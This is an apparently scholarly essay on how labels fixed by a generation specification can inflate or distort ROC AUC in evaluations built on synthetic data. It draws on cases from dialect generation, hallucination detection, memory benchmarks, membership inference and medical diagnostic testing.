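Call the size of each pile n. People move the same number of turns out of each class as they move in, so the human classes also have n turns each, and both AUCs are averages over n² pairs. Of these pairs, (1 − e)²n² consist of two uncontested turns. Exactly the same pairs appear in both calculations with the same turn counted as important, so they contribute equally to both. At worst, all the remaining pairs score 1 in one calculation while all the remaining pairs in the other score 0. Therefore:

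|specification AUC − human AUC| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)²

With 5% disagreement, the two AUCs can differ by at most 0.0975. The limit is 0.02 with 1% disagreement and 0.36 with 20%. These limits hold for any signal.

Only an unusual generator would reach the limit, because the contested turns meant as substantive would have to be the longest of all and those meant as filler the shortest. If a generator instead writes long text for 90% of the turns meant as substantive and 20% of those meant as filler, regardless of how people would label them, the difference at 5% disagreement is 0.035. A researcher who finds 5% disagreement and an AUC of 0.85 can be confident that the human AUC on the same balanced text is at least 0.75, and it is probably above 0.80.

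The guarantee is weaker when the two groups differ in size. The agent-memory study has 377 substantive and 106 filler turns. If people disagreed with 5% of the labels in each group, or 19 and 5 turns, they would call 363 turns substantive and 120 filler, which makes 43,560 pairs. Only 358 × 101 = 36,158 of those pairs, or 83%, would consist of uncontested turns, so the two AUCs could differ by up to 0.17 even though the disagreement rate is the same. The possible difference is this large because the 19 turns that people move to the filler group are only 5% of the substantive turns but make up 16% of the new filler group.

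### When real turns look different

All of these calculations concern the generated text. Text mismatch can change the AUC again.

Suppose that in real conversations 55% of important turns are long, and so are 45% of unimportant ones. People paste long messages about errors they need to fix only once, then answer a question that affects the next three months with "the second one". The AUC for length is then ½ + ½ × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.55. For the generator that follows its instructions, length has an AUC of 0.85 with the specification labels, 0.71 with human labels on the same turns, and 0.55 on the real turns. The drop from 0.85 to 0.71 comes from label disagreement, and the drop from 0.71 to 0.55 comes from text mismatch.

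Better labels reduce label errors, but they don't make generated turns more like real ones. If people read all 200 generated turns and agree with every label, the disagreement rate and the bound are both zero, so the AUC computed with human labels is exactly 0.85. The AUC on real turns is still 0.55, and the perfect agreement may make the researcher more inclined to trust the 0.85.

Text mismatch can also hide a useful signal. A generation specification might limit turns to between 30 and 40 words to keep the data tidy. Length would then have an AUC close to 0.5 on the generated turns, even if important turns are usually much longer in real conversations. Unlike the error from label disagreement, this error has no formula for its size or direction, because it depends on real text that the researcher doesn't have and would need to collect.

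### What happens when borderline turns are missing

Generated data is especially likely to underrepresent text that falls between filler and substance, which is common in real conversations. A model asked to write one or the other may produce an obvious example of it.

To see the effect, suppose that the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, and let d′ be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Take one random score from each class and subtract the unimportant turn's score from the important turn's. The difference also follows a bell curve. Its average is d′ and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

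AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A separation of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, and a separation of 2 gives 0.92. Word counts are usually too lopsided to follow a bell curve, but AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the formula works equally well if the logarithms of the counts follow one. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, use the same model in an audit of tests in which AI models judge whether a pictured scene is dangerous. They treat it as a reference point rather than a law, since real score distributions can have other shapes.

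Now suppose there are four kinds of turn, whose scores each have a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for obvious filler, 0.5 for borderline filler, 1.5 for borderline substance and 2 for obvious substance. If a dataset contains only obvious cases, the filler and substance averages differ by 2 and the AUC is 0.92. If it contains only borderline cases, they differ by 1 and the AUC is 0.76. With half of each, the AUC is 0.85, the average over the four pairings of a kind of filler with a kind of substance. Every label is correct in all three datasets, so the AUC changes only because the choice of turns does, as with the extra "Ok." turns earlier.

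In medicine this is called the spectrum effect. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, found two main reasons why so many tests had proved worthless after an optimistic introduction. Some studies included too narrow a range of ill and healthy people, and in some the interpretation of the test and the diagnosis were not independent. A researcher who relies on specification labels risks both problems.

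*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test is most likely to misclassify people near the cut-off for a disease, so it looks better in a study that includes few of them. A pregnancy test would do very well at an antenatal clinic, where most of the women are either definitely pregnant or accompanying a pregnant friend. It would do less well in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

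They also show how this could affect a decision. In a hypothetical example, a family doctor reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. The first compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. The second tested the general population and found 72% and 92%. If one in ten of the doctor's own patients with cold symptoms has a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection according to the first report but only 50% according to the second. The doctor might well prescribe antibiotics at 78% but hesitate at 50%.

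A generation specification with two classes resembles the first report because the researcher requests the important and unimportant turns separately. Kohn and colleagues warn that sampling ill and healthy people separately often produces "the sickest of the sick" and "the wellest of the well". But a specification could also ask for difficult cases, such as filler that mentions names and dates or important turns of three words. A dataset made up entirely of such cases would give a lower AUC than ordinary use would.

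Dropping contested turns can also inflate the AUC. If a researcher removes the 40 contested turns and keeps the 160 on which the specification and the readers agree, length has an AUC of 0.85 in both columns of the earlier table. The human AUC for all 200 turns is also 0.85 in the second column, but only 0.71 in the first. Kohn and colleagues describe a similar effect in studies that leave out patients with ambiguous test results, which raises both sensitivity and specificity. If the discarded turns are mostly borderline, the remaining labels are more reliable but the test is also easier, and the higher AUC reflects both.

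## What evidence shows that scores can follow the way test data was made?

The calculations so far used invented turns, so they show only what could happen. The closest thing to a real test is a study of Korean dialects. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) reports that one score fell from 91.8% to 8.1% when the method of making the training data changed and the scoring stayed the same. Three other scores for the same models did not fall.

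### One word list for writing and scoring

Researchers can license collections of Korean dialect speech but can't pass them on, so Han wanted to know how well synthetic text could replace them. The synthetic text came from rules that swap standard Korean words for regional ones. Han trained several copies of a language model on synthetic examples and one copy on real examples, and tested them on 1,000 items from five regions.

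The results are given as recovery, which is how much of the benefit of real data the synthetic data provides:

recovery = (score with synthetic data − score with no dialect training) / (score with real data − score with no dialect training)

When translating dialect into standard Korean, a model scored 50.7 with no dialect training, 69.6 after training on 8,600 synthetic examples and 80.1 after training on 8,600 real ones. The synthetic data raised the score by 18.9 points, or 64% of the 29.4-point gain from real data.

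Translation into dialect is harder to score. One of Han's measures, dialectness, counts the words on a list of known regional forms, or markers. Another, region match, measures whether the markers fit the requested region. A model trained on 26,600 synthetic examples recovered 92.3% of the real-data gain in dialectness and 119.3% of the gain in region match. Taken literally, the second figure means that the model learned more about regional speech from synthetic data than it would have from real data.

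Han doubted the measure and compared the list of markers with the rules. The rules could produce every marker the scorer counted, including all 8,802 for the Gangwon region.

In an English equivalent, a set of rules would turn "small" into "wee" and "child" into "bairn", and a scorer would detect Scots by counting "wee" and "bairn". A model trained on the rules' output would write "wee bairn" and get a high score, even if no Scot would phrase the rest of the sentence that way.

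To measure the effect, Han set aside 20% of the markers before generating any text. The rules could use only the remaining 80%, and the scorer counted only the markers set aside. In the Scots example, the training text would contain "wee" but not "bairn", and the score would depend on "bairn". Han compared the resulting model with one whose training text came from the full list. Both models were trained on 8,600 examples with the same mix of tasks and regions.

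| Measure | Recovery when the rules had every marker | Recovery when the rules lacked the scored markers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectness | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Region match | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Translating dialect into standard Korean | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Similarity to human dialect sentences | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The last three measures don't use the marker list. Their small rises are no larger than the differences between two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds.

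The 8.1% score reflects a real weakness, since the model hardly ever produced regional words that its training text lacked. But the 91.8% score can't be a good measure of how well the model writes dialect in general. If it were, the model's sentences should have become less similar to human ones when the score fell 84 points, but they didn't.

The two lists were not perfectly separated, because the scorer also counts words with a listed ending, and 239 of the 8,600 training sentences (2.8%) contained such a word. These leaks should raise the score, so they probably don't explain the fall, although Han doesn't claim to be certain of their effect. The two training sets also shared only about two thirds of their source sentences, and each result in the table comes from a single training run. Four other runs with the shorter list recovered between 8.4% and 28.1% of dialectness, so the drop varied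 in size but was always large.

Han also tried the reverse, keeping a trained model fixed and changing the scorer's word list. The new lists mixed words the rules could produce with words they couldn't. For each level of overlap, Han drew 200 lists of 1,168 words per region and rescored sentences the model had already written.

| Share of the scorer's words that the rules could produce | Gap in dialectness between the real-data model and the untrained one | Median recovery | Range for 95% of the lists |
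|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.015 | −54.8% | −191.4% to 9.5% |
| 25% | 0.021 | −0.9% | −70.4% to 40.9% |
| 50% | 0.028 | 32.8% | −7.9% to 63.9% |
| 75% | 0.036 | 58.6% | 30.2% to 79.6% |
| 100% | 0.045 | 84.8% | 73.7% to 96.8% |

The same sentences look like a failure or a near-complete success depending on the list. However, the −54.8% is less dramatic than it seems, because recovery is calculated by dividing by the gap in the second column, which is three times smaller at the top of the table than at the bottom. The model scored about 0.008 below the untrained one, and the same shortfall would be −18% with the gap at the bottom of the table.

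Han did not ask any dialect speakers to judge the sentences. Comparing them with human sentences is an imperfect substitute, because a good dialect sentence can differ from the single version it is compared with. So the experiment shows that dialectness depends heavily on the word list, but it does not show how good the model's dialect is.

Dialectness also differs from ROC AUC because it has no positive and negative items to rank, so an 84-point fall in recovery can't be converted into a fall in the AUC of length. The mechanism still carries over to the agent-memory study, where the generation specification both shapes the text and decides what counts as success. When one source does both, a high score may show only that the text matches the success criterion.

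The dialect markers are genuine regional words, so the experiment isn't evidence of wrong labels. Text mismatch can't easily explain the drop, since both training sets consisted of the same kind of synthetic sentence. The score followed a cue from how the data was constructed. Han could find this cue unusually easily by comparing two lists word by word. A model's habit of writing short filler would be harder to find because it isn't on any list.

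### Cues left by human writers

People who write to instructions leave cues too. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To make test data, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence such as "A man is playing a guitar" and asked them to write a second sentence that fit a given label. The label came from the request, so it was a specification label with a person as the generator. A worker in a hurry can contradict almost any sentence by starting with "Nobody is", and those words then become a cue to the label.

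The second sentence is called the hypothesis. Han cites two 2018 papers, by Gururangan and colleagues and by Poliak and colleagues, which found that a classifier could score well from the hypothesis alone. Whether "Nobody is playing an instrument" contradicts another sentence depends on that other sentence, so a classifier that isn't given that other sentence can beat chance only by using traces of how people wrote the hypotheses. This can happen even if every label is correct. The finding is stronger evidence of a construction cue than an AUC of 0.77 for length, because a turn's length may have a real connection with its importance.

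For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts with records of which ones people preferred. On one question-and-answer site, a classifier given only the words of an answer predicted the answer's success with an AUC of 0.658. A classifier given only the question reached 0.650, so the first result was little evidence that the classifier could recognize a good answer. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the question-only AUC fell to 0.469, while the answer-only AUC was still 0.621.

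Gill, Ravichander and Marasović reported in 2025 that generated test sets can be formally valid and still be easier than the ones people write.

### Detecting made-up answers

Tests of hallucination detectors are a good place to look for such cues, because researchers often have a language model write the wrong answers. HaluEval, a popular test, pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones generated by ChatGPT. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried 22 detection methods on HaluEval and five other collections, and argue that much of the field's progress comes from the way the tests were built.

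Most of the methods look for signs of error in a model's internal activity, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested a baseline that uses only the wording of the answers. They report that it reached a ROC AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval. In four of the six collections, including HaluEval, the text given to the model contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer. In the other two, a model answered freely and someone labelled its answers afterwards. They report that the baseline fell to about 0.5 on these two, and that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on one of them, RAGTruth.

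If those figures are right, a method could do very well on HaluEval by picking up differences in wording. But the paper's results table doesn't fully match them. It lists no score for the text-only baseline on RAGTruth, and on HaluBench, the other collection of free answers, that baseline scored 0.77, well above chance. On RAGTruth, 19 of the 22 methods are within the stated range, but one scored 0.78, another scored 0.39, and a third has no score because it doesn't work with free answers.

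The formula for the baseline raises a further problem. It is:

s = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

Here tfidf turns each answer into a list of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily, and cos measures how similar two lists are. The formula therefore gives one number per pair of answers, but computing an AUC requires one score per answer.

Suppose three pairs have the numbers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and both answers in each pair receive that pair's number as their score. When each hallucinated answer is compared with each correct one, the hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the nine comparisons, ties in three and scores lower in three. Counting each tie as half gives 4.5/9, or 0.5. The result is the same for any number of pairs because the two classes always have identical sets of scores, so the printed formula can't produce 0.98 in this way.

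Another possibility is that the researchers compared each answer with the reference. The correct answer would match itself perfectly and any wrong answer with different words would score lower, so the AUC would be close to 1 once reversed. But this method would work just as well on a test without any cues. This explanation also doesn't fit the baseline's score of only 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which also has paired answers. A classifier trained on the wording could produce all these values, but the paper doesn't describe one. The 0.98 is weak evidence until someone explains how it was calculated.

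A more useful result from the same paper concerns DRIFT, the researchers' own method, which learns to recognize hallucinations from changes in a model's internal activity between layers. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's original answers but 0.62 when the researchers repeated the test with freely generated answers. They conclude that most of the original score came from how the test was built.

The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 could also have happened because the new task is harder. When asked for a wrong answer, ChatGPT may give an obvious one. Asked who wrote *Frankenstein*, it might reply "Jane Austen", while a model that answers freely is more likely to name Mary Shelley and get the date wrong. A detector might recognize the first error as false without relying on a construction cue, yet miss the second. The fall would then be a spectrum effect, caused by the change in the kind of errors being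 tested.

Results on the other collections don't show whether a cue or difficulty explains the scores. DRIFT scored 0.91 on HaluBench and 0.47 on RAGTruth, even though both use free answers, so free answers alone don't make detection impossible. The two collections cover different subjects, and experts labelled RAGTruth while an automatic judge labelled HaluBench. To separate the effect of a cue from that of difficulty, a researcher would have to keep the errors the same and change only the wording around them.

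Hussain and Kantarcioglu provide good evidence of text mismatch, since a score on ChatGPT's deliberate errors didn't carry over to errors that arise in ordinary use. Their results make it plausible that construction cues caused the drop, but don't prove it. They also don't show that HaluEval's labels are wrong.

### Length as a cue and as a real signal

Length has the largest weight of any feature in the agent-memory study, and it often separates hallucinated answers from correct ones too. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compares 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question from the same source, but the hallucinated ones average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words, so a program could correctly label every shorter answer as faithful from its length alone. Checking for numbers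 is much less useful for telling the answers apart, since 71.1% of the hallucinated answers and 66.9% of the faithful ones contain one.

Wrong answers can also be longer when nobody asked for a wrong answer, so their extra length does not necessarily come from how the test data was made. *HalluCXR* (2026) examines what AI models write about chest x-rays. Reports with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, against 402 for those without one, and length predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.782. Among the longest fifth of the reports, 97.3% contained at least one hallucination.

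That might happen because a long report makes more statements than a short one, and a single false statement is enough for a report to count as hallucinated. In that case, length is a real but crude warning sign.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also finds that length alone often detects hallucinations as well as much more elaborate detectors do, and that hallucinated answers tend to be longer on HaluEval too. Length may be informative, the elaborate detectors may mostly measure length, or the model that judged the answers may have judged long ones more strictly. The AUC would be high in all three cases.

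The 0.782 for x-ray reports is almost the same as the 0.77 for length in the agent-memory study. Nobody wrote the x-ray reports to fit a label, so a value of that size can occur without a cue from how the data was made. That is a reason not to treat 0.77 as a sign of such a cue. It doesn't show that 0.77 is right, because being hallucinated and being worth remembering are different properties.

### Tests that a simple rule can solve

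In other cases, there is little doubt that the score comes from how the test data was made. For example, Spangher and colleagues used patent data to test whether a system could read a patent claim and tell whether any of eight earlier documents already disclosed the idea. For claims that a patent examiner had rejected, the eight documents included one the examiner had cited. For the other claims, all eight were fillers from the same technical field.

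The cited document was present for 99.66% of the rejected claims and none of the others. The formula for a yes-or-no signal gives the AUC of its presence alone:

½ + ½ × (0.9966 − 0) = 0.9983

Spangher and colleagues report exactly this value. A system that could tell an examiner's citation from a filler would look almost perfect without working out whether the document disclosed the idea. Position was also a cue, because the cited document came last of the eight 86.6% of the time. The researchers warn against using the data for this purpose without first shuffling the documents and removing the examiner's citation.

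The patent labels are also partly wrong for the question. The researchers treated a claim as a negative if the examiner hadn't rejected it, but the examiner may not have reached that claim yet, or may have rejected it later. Many of the rejections also had nothing to do with earlier documents. But the 0.9983 comes from the rule for choosing the documents, which depended on the label, rather than from these labeling faults.

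The same project also labeled "friction" in mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. A proposed change counted as free of friction if it had no review threads. Numerical metadata predicted the label with a score of 0.78, but Spangher and colleagues retired the label as circular. It was defined by review activity, which features such as the number of comments would largely measure too. This is close to the incorporation bias in the heart-failure study. The problem concerns how the label was defined, and it could exist even if every case was recorded correctly.

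*ConvMemory* (Pan, 2026) describes a small system for finding the right memory in a long conversation. It reports that a series of synthetic tests made during the system's development were flawed because a trivial method could find the correct answer in each one. In some tests, it was enough to choose the most recent memory or to treat a memory's position as its date. In others, a trained detector could recover the rule that had produced the answers.

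Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an assistant can keep track of facts that change. She has a model write "I live in Leeds" early in a conversation and "I've moved to York" later, then asks where the user lives. The later statement is always correct, so a program that picks the last city mentioned gets full marks. In a real conversation, the user might mention Leeds again while telling a story about an old neighbour, and the same program would wrongly answer "Leeds".

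Pan's newest test is better, but its results still need care. For questions about the present, the system put the right memory first 73.6% of the time when it ordered memories by when the events happened, only slightly more than the 70.9% from ordering them by when they were written. For questions about a past date, the full system reached 94.75%, against 14.5% without a rule that uses the date in the question. Pan wrote that rule by hand, so the gain is little evidence of what the system learned. A single average over both kinds of question would have hidden this.

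Choosing the most recent memories works much less well on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations that Pan did not create. It placed about 53% of the needed memories in the top ten, the same as a plain search by similarity of meaning, while ConvMemory found 75%. The difference suggests that the simple rules did well on the earlier tests more because of features of those tests than because the rules suit memory tasks in general.

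Pan's account is evidence of construction cues, and the answers marked correct may well have been correct. It is one developer's recollection and gives figures only for the latest version, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But it concerns the same kind of data as the agent-memory study, where position makes up nearly a third of the importance score.

### When generated text lowers the score

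Generated text can also make a good signal look misleading. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, studied membership inference, the task of determining whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest method uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. Loss is usually a little lower on text the model was trained on.

The researchers applied the method to GPT-Neo 2.7B, an openly available language model. The AUC was 0.66 on Wikipedia passages written by people, some from the model's training data and some not. They then replaced the passages from outside the training data with text by another model, Llama 3.1, which continued each passage from its first 30 tokens. The AUC fell to 0.20.

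An AUC of 0.20 means that in 80% of pairs, the machine-written passage looked more like training data than a passage the model had trained on. Language models write by choosing likely words, and words that are likely under one model are usually likely under another. As a result, GPT-Neo had a lower loss on Llama's text than on real Wikipedia articles from its own training data, and the method in effect detected machine-written text.

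The effect depends on the writer and on the signal. The zlib method, for example, divides the loss by the size of the text after compression. These are its results on the Wikipedia data, next to those of the plain loss:

| Who wrote the passages from outside the training data | AUC of loss | AUC of zlib |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
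| Llama 3.1 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

Naseh and Mireshghallah describe zlib as more robust because its AUC stays above 0.5. That seems too generous, since its AUC is only 0.62 on human text, and the 0.96 with Llama 2's text is therefore also misleading because it overstates how well the method works. A researcher who had only the generated passages would conclude that zlib is excellent and plain loss is useless, when the two are about equally good on human writing.

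The labels in this experiment were correct, since the new passages weren't in the training data. There was a text mismatch because machine-written passages are a poor substitute for human ones, and it became a construction cue because only one class had machine-written text. If a model had rewritten the passages in both classes, the loss might have fallen in both, and the effect on the AUC could have been much smaller.

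### Conversations with two writers

Memory tests can also have a different writer for each class. *D-MEM* (Song and Xin, 2026) presents a memory system designed to skip unimportant turns, and a benchmark called LoCoMo-Noise to test it. The benchmark takes conversations from LoCoMo and adds turns written by GPT-4o-mini that an assistant should ignore. Of these added turns, 40% are filler ("Yeah doing well!"), 30% are status updates ("brb getting coffee") and 30% are abrupt changes of subject ("Did you see the game?"). In the main test, three quarters of all turns are added noise.

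The noise turns go in at random positions, so their position shouldn't reveal which turns are noise. But GPT-4o-mini wrote every noise turn, and every original turn comes from an older dataset. If GPT-4o-mini's writing has a distinctive feature, such as frequent exclamation marks, a system could learn to recognize GPT-4o-mini's style and appear to recognize unimportance. It would then fail with a real user, who writes both the coffee message and the one about the peanut allergy.

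This is a risk, and Song and Xin's results don't show that it has affected their system. If anything, they point the other way. The system skipped 53.9% of the original turns and only 43.2% of the noise. In other words, it kept 46.1% of the turns meant to matter and 56.8% of those meant not to, so the AUC of its decision to keep a turn is:

½ + ½ × (0.461 − 0.568) ≈ 0.45

A system that had learned to spot GPT-4o-mini's style as a sign of noise would have done far better than that.

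Song and Xin suggest that some of the noise sounds plausible enough to keep, and that many of the original turns are small talk. If so, the labels are partly wrong, because the benchmark treats every original turn as a possible source of facts. But the system also made mistakes, sometimes skipping short statements of fact that later questions were about, such as a person's occupation. The skip rates alone can't show how much of the 0.45 comes from the labels and how much from the system. Song and Xin's main results don't depend on this distinction, since they measure how well the system answers questions and how many tokens it uses.

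The agent-memory study had one model write both the filler turns and the substantive ones, which avoids the most obvious way for scores to follow how the test data was made. But the same model can still write differently when asked for filler than when asked for substance.

A small experiment could show whether the turns in LoCoMo-Noise contain cues to who wrote them. Readers who don't know where each turn came from would pick out the original turns that are only small talk, and a researcher would train a classifier to distinguish these from GPT-4o-mini's filler. Neither group is worth remembering, so the classifier couldn't rely on importance. An AUC near 0.5 on unseen turns would be reassuring, while an AUC near 1 would mean that a memory system could score well on the benchmark by recognizing who wrote each turn.

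## When are labels fixed in advance sound, and how can the data be made safer?

A researcher who plants a fact in a generated conversation knows the right answer to a question about it, while someone who works out the answers from a finished conversation can make mistakes. LoCoMo's answers were worked out from finished conversations, and an audit cited in *Ground Truth First* found 99 errors serious enough to affect scores among its 1,540 answers.

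Planted facts can also be fictional, so a model can't know them already. On another memory benchmark discussed in the same paper, leading models scored 70% to 85% from general knowledge when the test used real names. A program can also invent as many users as a researcher wants, so if she has tuned her system too closely to one test set, she can generate a new one.

There are good reasons to fix labels in advance, and they apply most fully when the instruction itself makes the label true. If a program assigns a fictional user an employer, the label naming that employer is correct. But a generator instructed to write something important may produce something unimportant, and the label would then be wrong.

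### Facts that exist before the text

Quentin Spencer designed the test in *Ground Truth First* to measure how memory systems perform as a user's history grows. Before a model wrote any text, a script fixed a timeline of facts for each fictional user. Each fact had the dates between which it was true, a class for how long facts of that kind usually last, and a source, such as a chat or an email from someone else. The questions came from the timeline rather than the text.

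If the timeline has a user working at Halden Press until 14 May and at Corvid Labs afterwards, the question "Where did the user work in April?" has one right answer, Halden Press, however often both names come up later.

The dates let Spencer ask questions at three points in each history and know what was true at each one. After three weeks, a system that kept a summary of limited size answered 81.2% of questions correctly, against 75.9% for one that stored facts in a graph without a size limit. After nine weeks, the graph system was ahead, 90.4% to 78.4%. On questions about the oldest material, the summary system's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 72.2% because it had discarded old facts to make room. The histories came from only six simulated users, but the result shows why planted facts are useful. With real conversations, a researcher would have to establish by hand which facts were still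 true in week nine.

The text still has to express the planted facts. To check that it did, Spencer gave a model all the text and asked it all 220 questions. The model answered 215 correctly. The other five depended on facts that appeared only in messages from other people, such as a relative's email, and the model declined to state them as true. The timeline specified what the relative's email was about, but not whether an assistant should believe it.

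Even when the answer is fixed in advance, the score depends on how a grader decides whether a response matches it. In Spencer's study, two models graded the same 8,985 responses against the same planted answers and agreed on 87.9% of them. The stricter model gave scores about 8 to 12 percentage points lower.

### Definite answers and judgements

The question of which employer the program planted has a definite answer, but deciding whether something is worth remembering requires a judgement about what the assistant is for, and that can't be determined from the timeline.

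Some labels are definite because they follow from how the researchers define the class. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses artificial images made from 16 visual patterns, and each class has rules about which patterns an image must contain. An image that satisfies a rule belongs to the class, so no annotator could reasonably disagree with its label.

Other labels are definite because a program can check the finished text. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, study how well one language model can convey a concept to another. To test their method where the truth is known, they include rules such as "this text contains at least one question mark". Code applies the rule to the text itself, so the label stays correct even if the writer ignored an instruction. They also cite a much less definite case, a study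 of jokes in which people's agreement about a premise's originality had a kappa of only 0.19.

Code can't check whether something is worth remembering, but a researcher can sometimes ask a narrower question that code can check. For example, she could label a turn important if it contains a delivery address from a list she planted. The label would be definite, but it would miss a turn like "Use the second address", which matters but contains no address. Any AUC computed from these labels would measure how well a signal detects planted addresses.

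### Planting a signal to test the software

Labels fixed in advance are also sound when a researcher is testing whether her own measuring software works. In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) describe a prototype that looks for 14 findings in chest x-rays and drafts a report. To test it, they generated 1,400 images that resembled x-rays. For seven of the findings, such as a mass or an effusion, the generator drew a visible blob, and for the other seven it drew nothing.

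They then trained a classifier on these images and tested it on 350 it had not seen. The seven findings with a blob had an average ROC AUC of 0.917, and the seven without one averaged 0.533. The lowest value in the first group was 0.866, and the highest in the second was 0.620.

Working software should produce this result. If a bug had attached the labels to the wrong images, the first seven findings would have scored near 0.5. If the test labels had leaked into training, the other seven could have scored well above 0.5. These checks work even if the blob for "mass" doesn't look like a tumour.

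For the same reason, the control isn't evidence of clinical validity, and Nagarajan and Venkatapathy don't claim it is. When they trained a classifier on real x-rays, the AUC for a mass was 0.696, compared with 0.979 on the artificial images. At the default threshold, the classifier trained on real x-rays never predicted 11 of the 14 findings in 12,000 test images.

A researcher could run a simpler control on the 483 turns from the agent-memory study by shuffling the labels at random and recalculating the AUC for length. The values should centre on 0.5, with a standard error of

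√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12n₁n₀)] = √[484 / (12 × 377 × 106)] ≈ 0.032

About 95% of shuffles should therefore give an AUC between 0.44 and 0.56. If they gave 0.65, the calculation would have a bug. The actual AUC of 0.77 is far outside that range, so the model almost certainly wrote longer turns when asked for substance. Shuffling can't show whether people would find those turns more important.

### Damage levels in place of human ratings

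Researchers usually test automatic measures of text quality against human ratings. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) replaces those ratings with the level of damage a language model was told to introduce. The model is given a good reference text and asked for a version at one of six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. If the reference is "The museum opened in 1891", a harmless paraphrase might be "The museum opened its doors in 1891" and a severe fabrication "The museum burned down before it could open." A good measure should score the fabrication lower.

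The damage level is a specification label, but the researchers compared it with human judgement. They ranked a set of quality measures by how well each followed the damage levels, and again by how well each followed human ratings of other texts, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical.

For questions about regional knowledge in Czech and Slovak, the correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.96, depending on which model did the damage and whether its prompt included examples. For translation from English into Czech, it was 0.28 to 0.49. For news summaries, it was 0.04 in one setting using Llama 3.3 and 0.83 in one using Qwen 3. For translation from Czech into Ukrainian, it was 0.79 to 0.95, but Eigler and colleagues attribute part of this to a technical fault. One family of measures ignored Cyrillic letters, so it did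 badly under both kinds of label, which made the ranking easy.

A wrong date is clearly damage, whereas the quality of a summary depends partly on what a reader wanted from it. This difference may explain some of the pattern, but not all, because the correlation on a set of English reading questions ranged from 0.21 to 0.87. The researchers tried five wordings of the damage instructions and found that the choice mattered little, but they tested this only on the Czech questions, where the method already worked well.

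Even a perfect correlation here would show only that the generated data put the measures in the right order. The agent-memory study's importance weights also depend on the size of each signal's AUC, so length could rightly rank above recency and still get far too much weight.

### When the definition changes the label

A specification for importance has to define it, even if only through the word "filler". *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) tests how much the choice of definition matters when language models label existing texts. For each concept, the researchers either paraphrased the definition in the prompt or replaced it with a competing one. Replacing the definition changed more labels, on average, than paraphrasing it did for every concept tested. For terrorism, one model labeled 17.1% of texts indeterminate under one definition and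 71.2% under another.

This is partly reassuring because it suggests that the models applied the definitions they received. But labels based on one definition may not be suitable for studying another. If one researcher defines importance as "useful next month" and another as "useful for the current task", their generators will probably put "Use the second address" in different classes, even though each set of labels could be consistent with its own specification.

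Having a second model check every generated item against the specification helps, but it may not catch every error. In *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents*, one version of the generator used a program to check that each sentence mentioned the required features, such as "soup" or "service", and a model to check the opinion about them. A separate model judged that 78.17% of this version's examples kept the intended features, up from 43.89% with plain prompting. For opinions, the figure rose from 72.94% to 80.37%. The judge still rejected about a fifth of the checked version's sentences, even though they had all passed both checks. Some of those rejections may be the judge's mistakes.

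A checking model's verdict may also depend too little on the question it is asked. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 health conversations in which the researchers reversed the criterion and left the response unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time. The judge did so for only 16.8% of the responses from Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama. A third model wrote the reversed criteria, so a few may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain so many failures. Anyone who uses a model to check filler turns should therefore ask it both "Is this filler?" and "Is there anything here worth keeping?", and reject the turn if it answers yes to both.

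### Correct labels on an easy test

Checking labels also won't show whether the test is hard enough. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, to recreate parts of two human-written reading tests, one about negation and the other about quantities. After the prompts had been improved over several rounds, one researcher judged 72.8% of the generated negation questions and 88.7% of the quantity questions valid. The quantity prompt had produced 16 valid questions out of 16 in a pilot, so a small check can make a prompt look more reliable than it is.

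The model also made small changes to the passages, such as changing what a sentence denies. Language researchers who compared these edits with human ones generally judged that the generated edits followed the guidelines better. But the human edits were harder for the tested models, and the models ranked differently on them. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits may have followed the guidelines better because they were simpler. A newer generator might write harder items, but checking validity alone wouldn't show whether it had.

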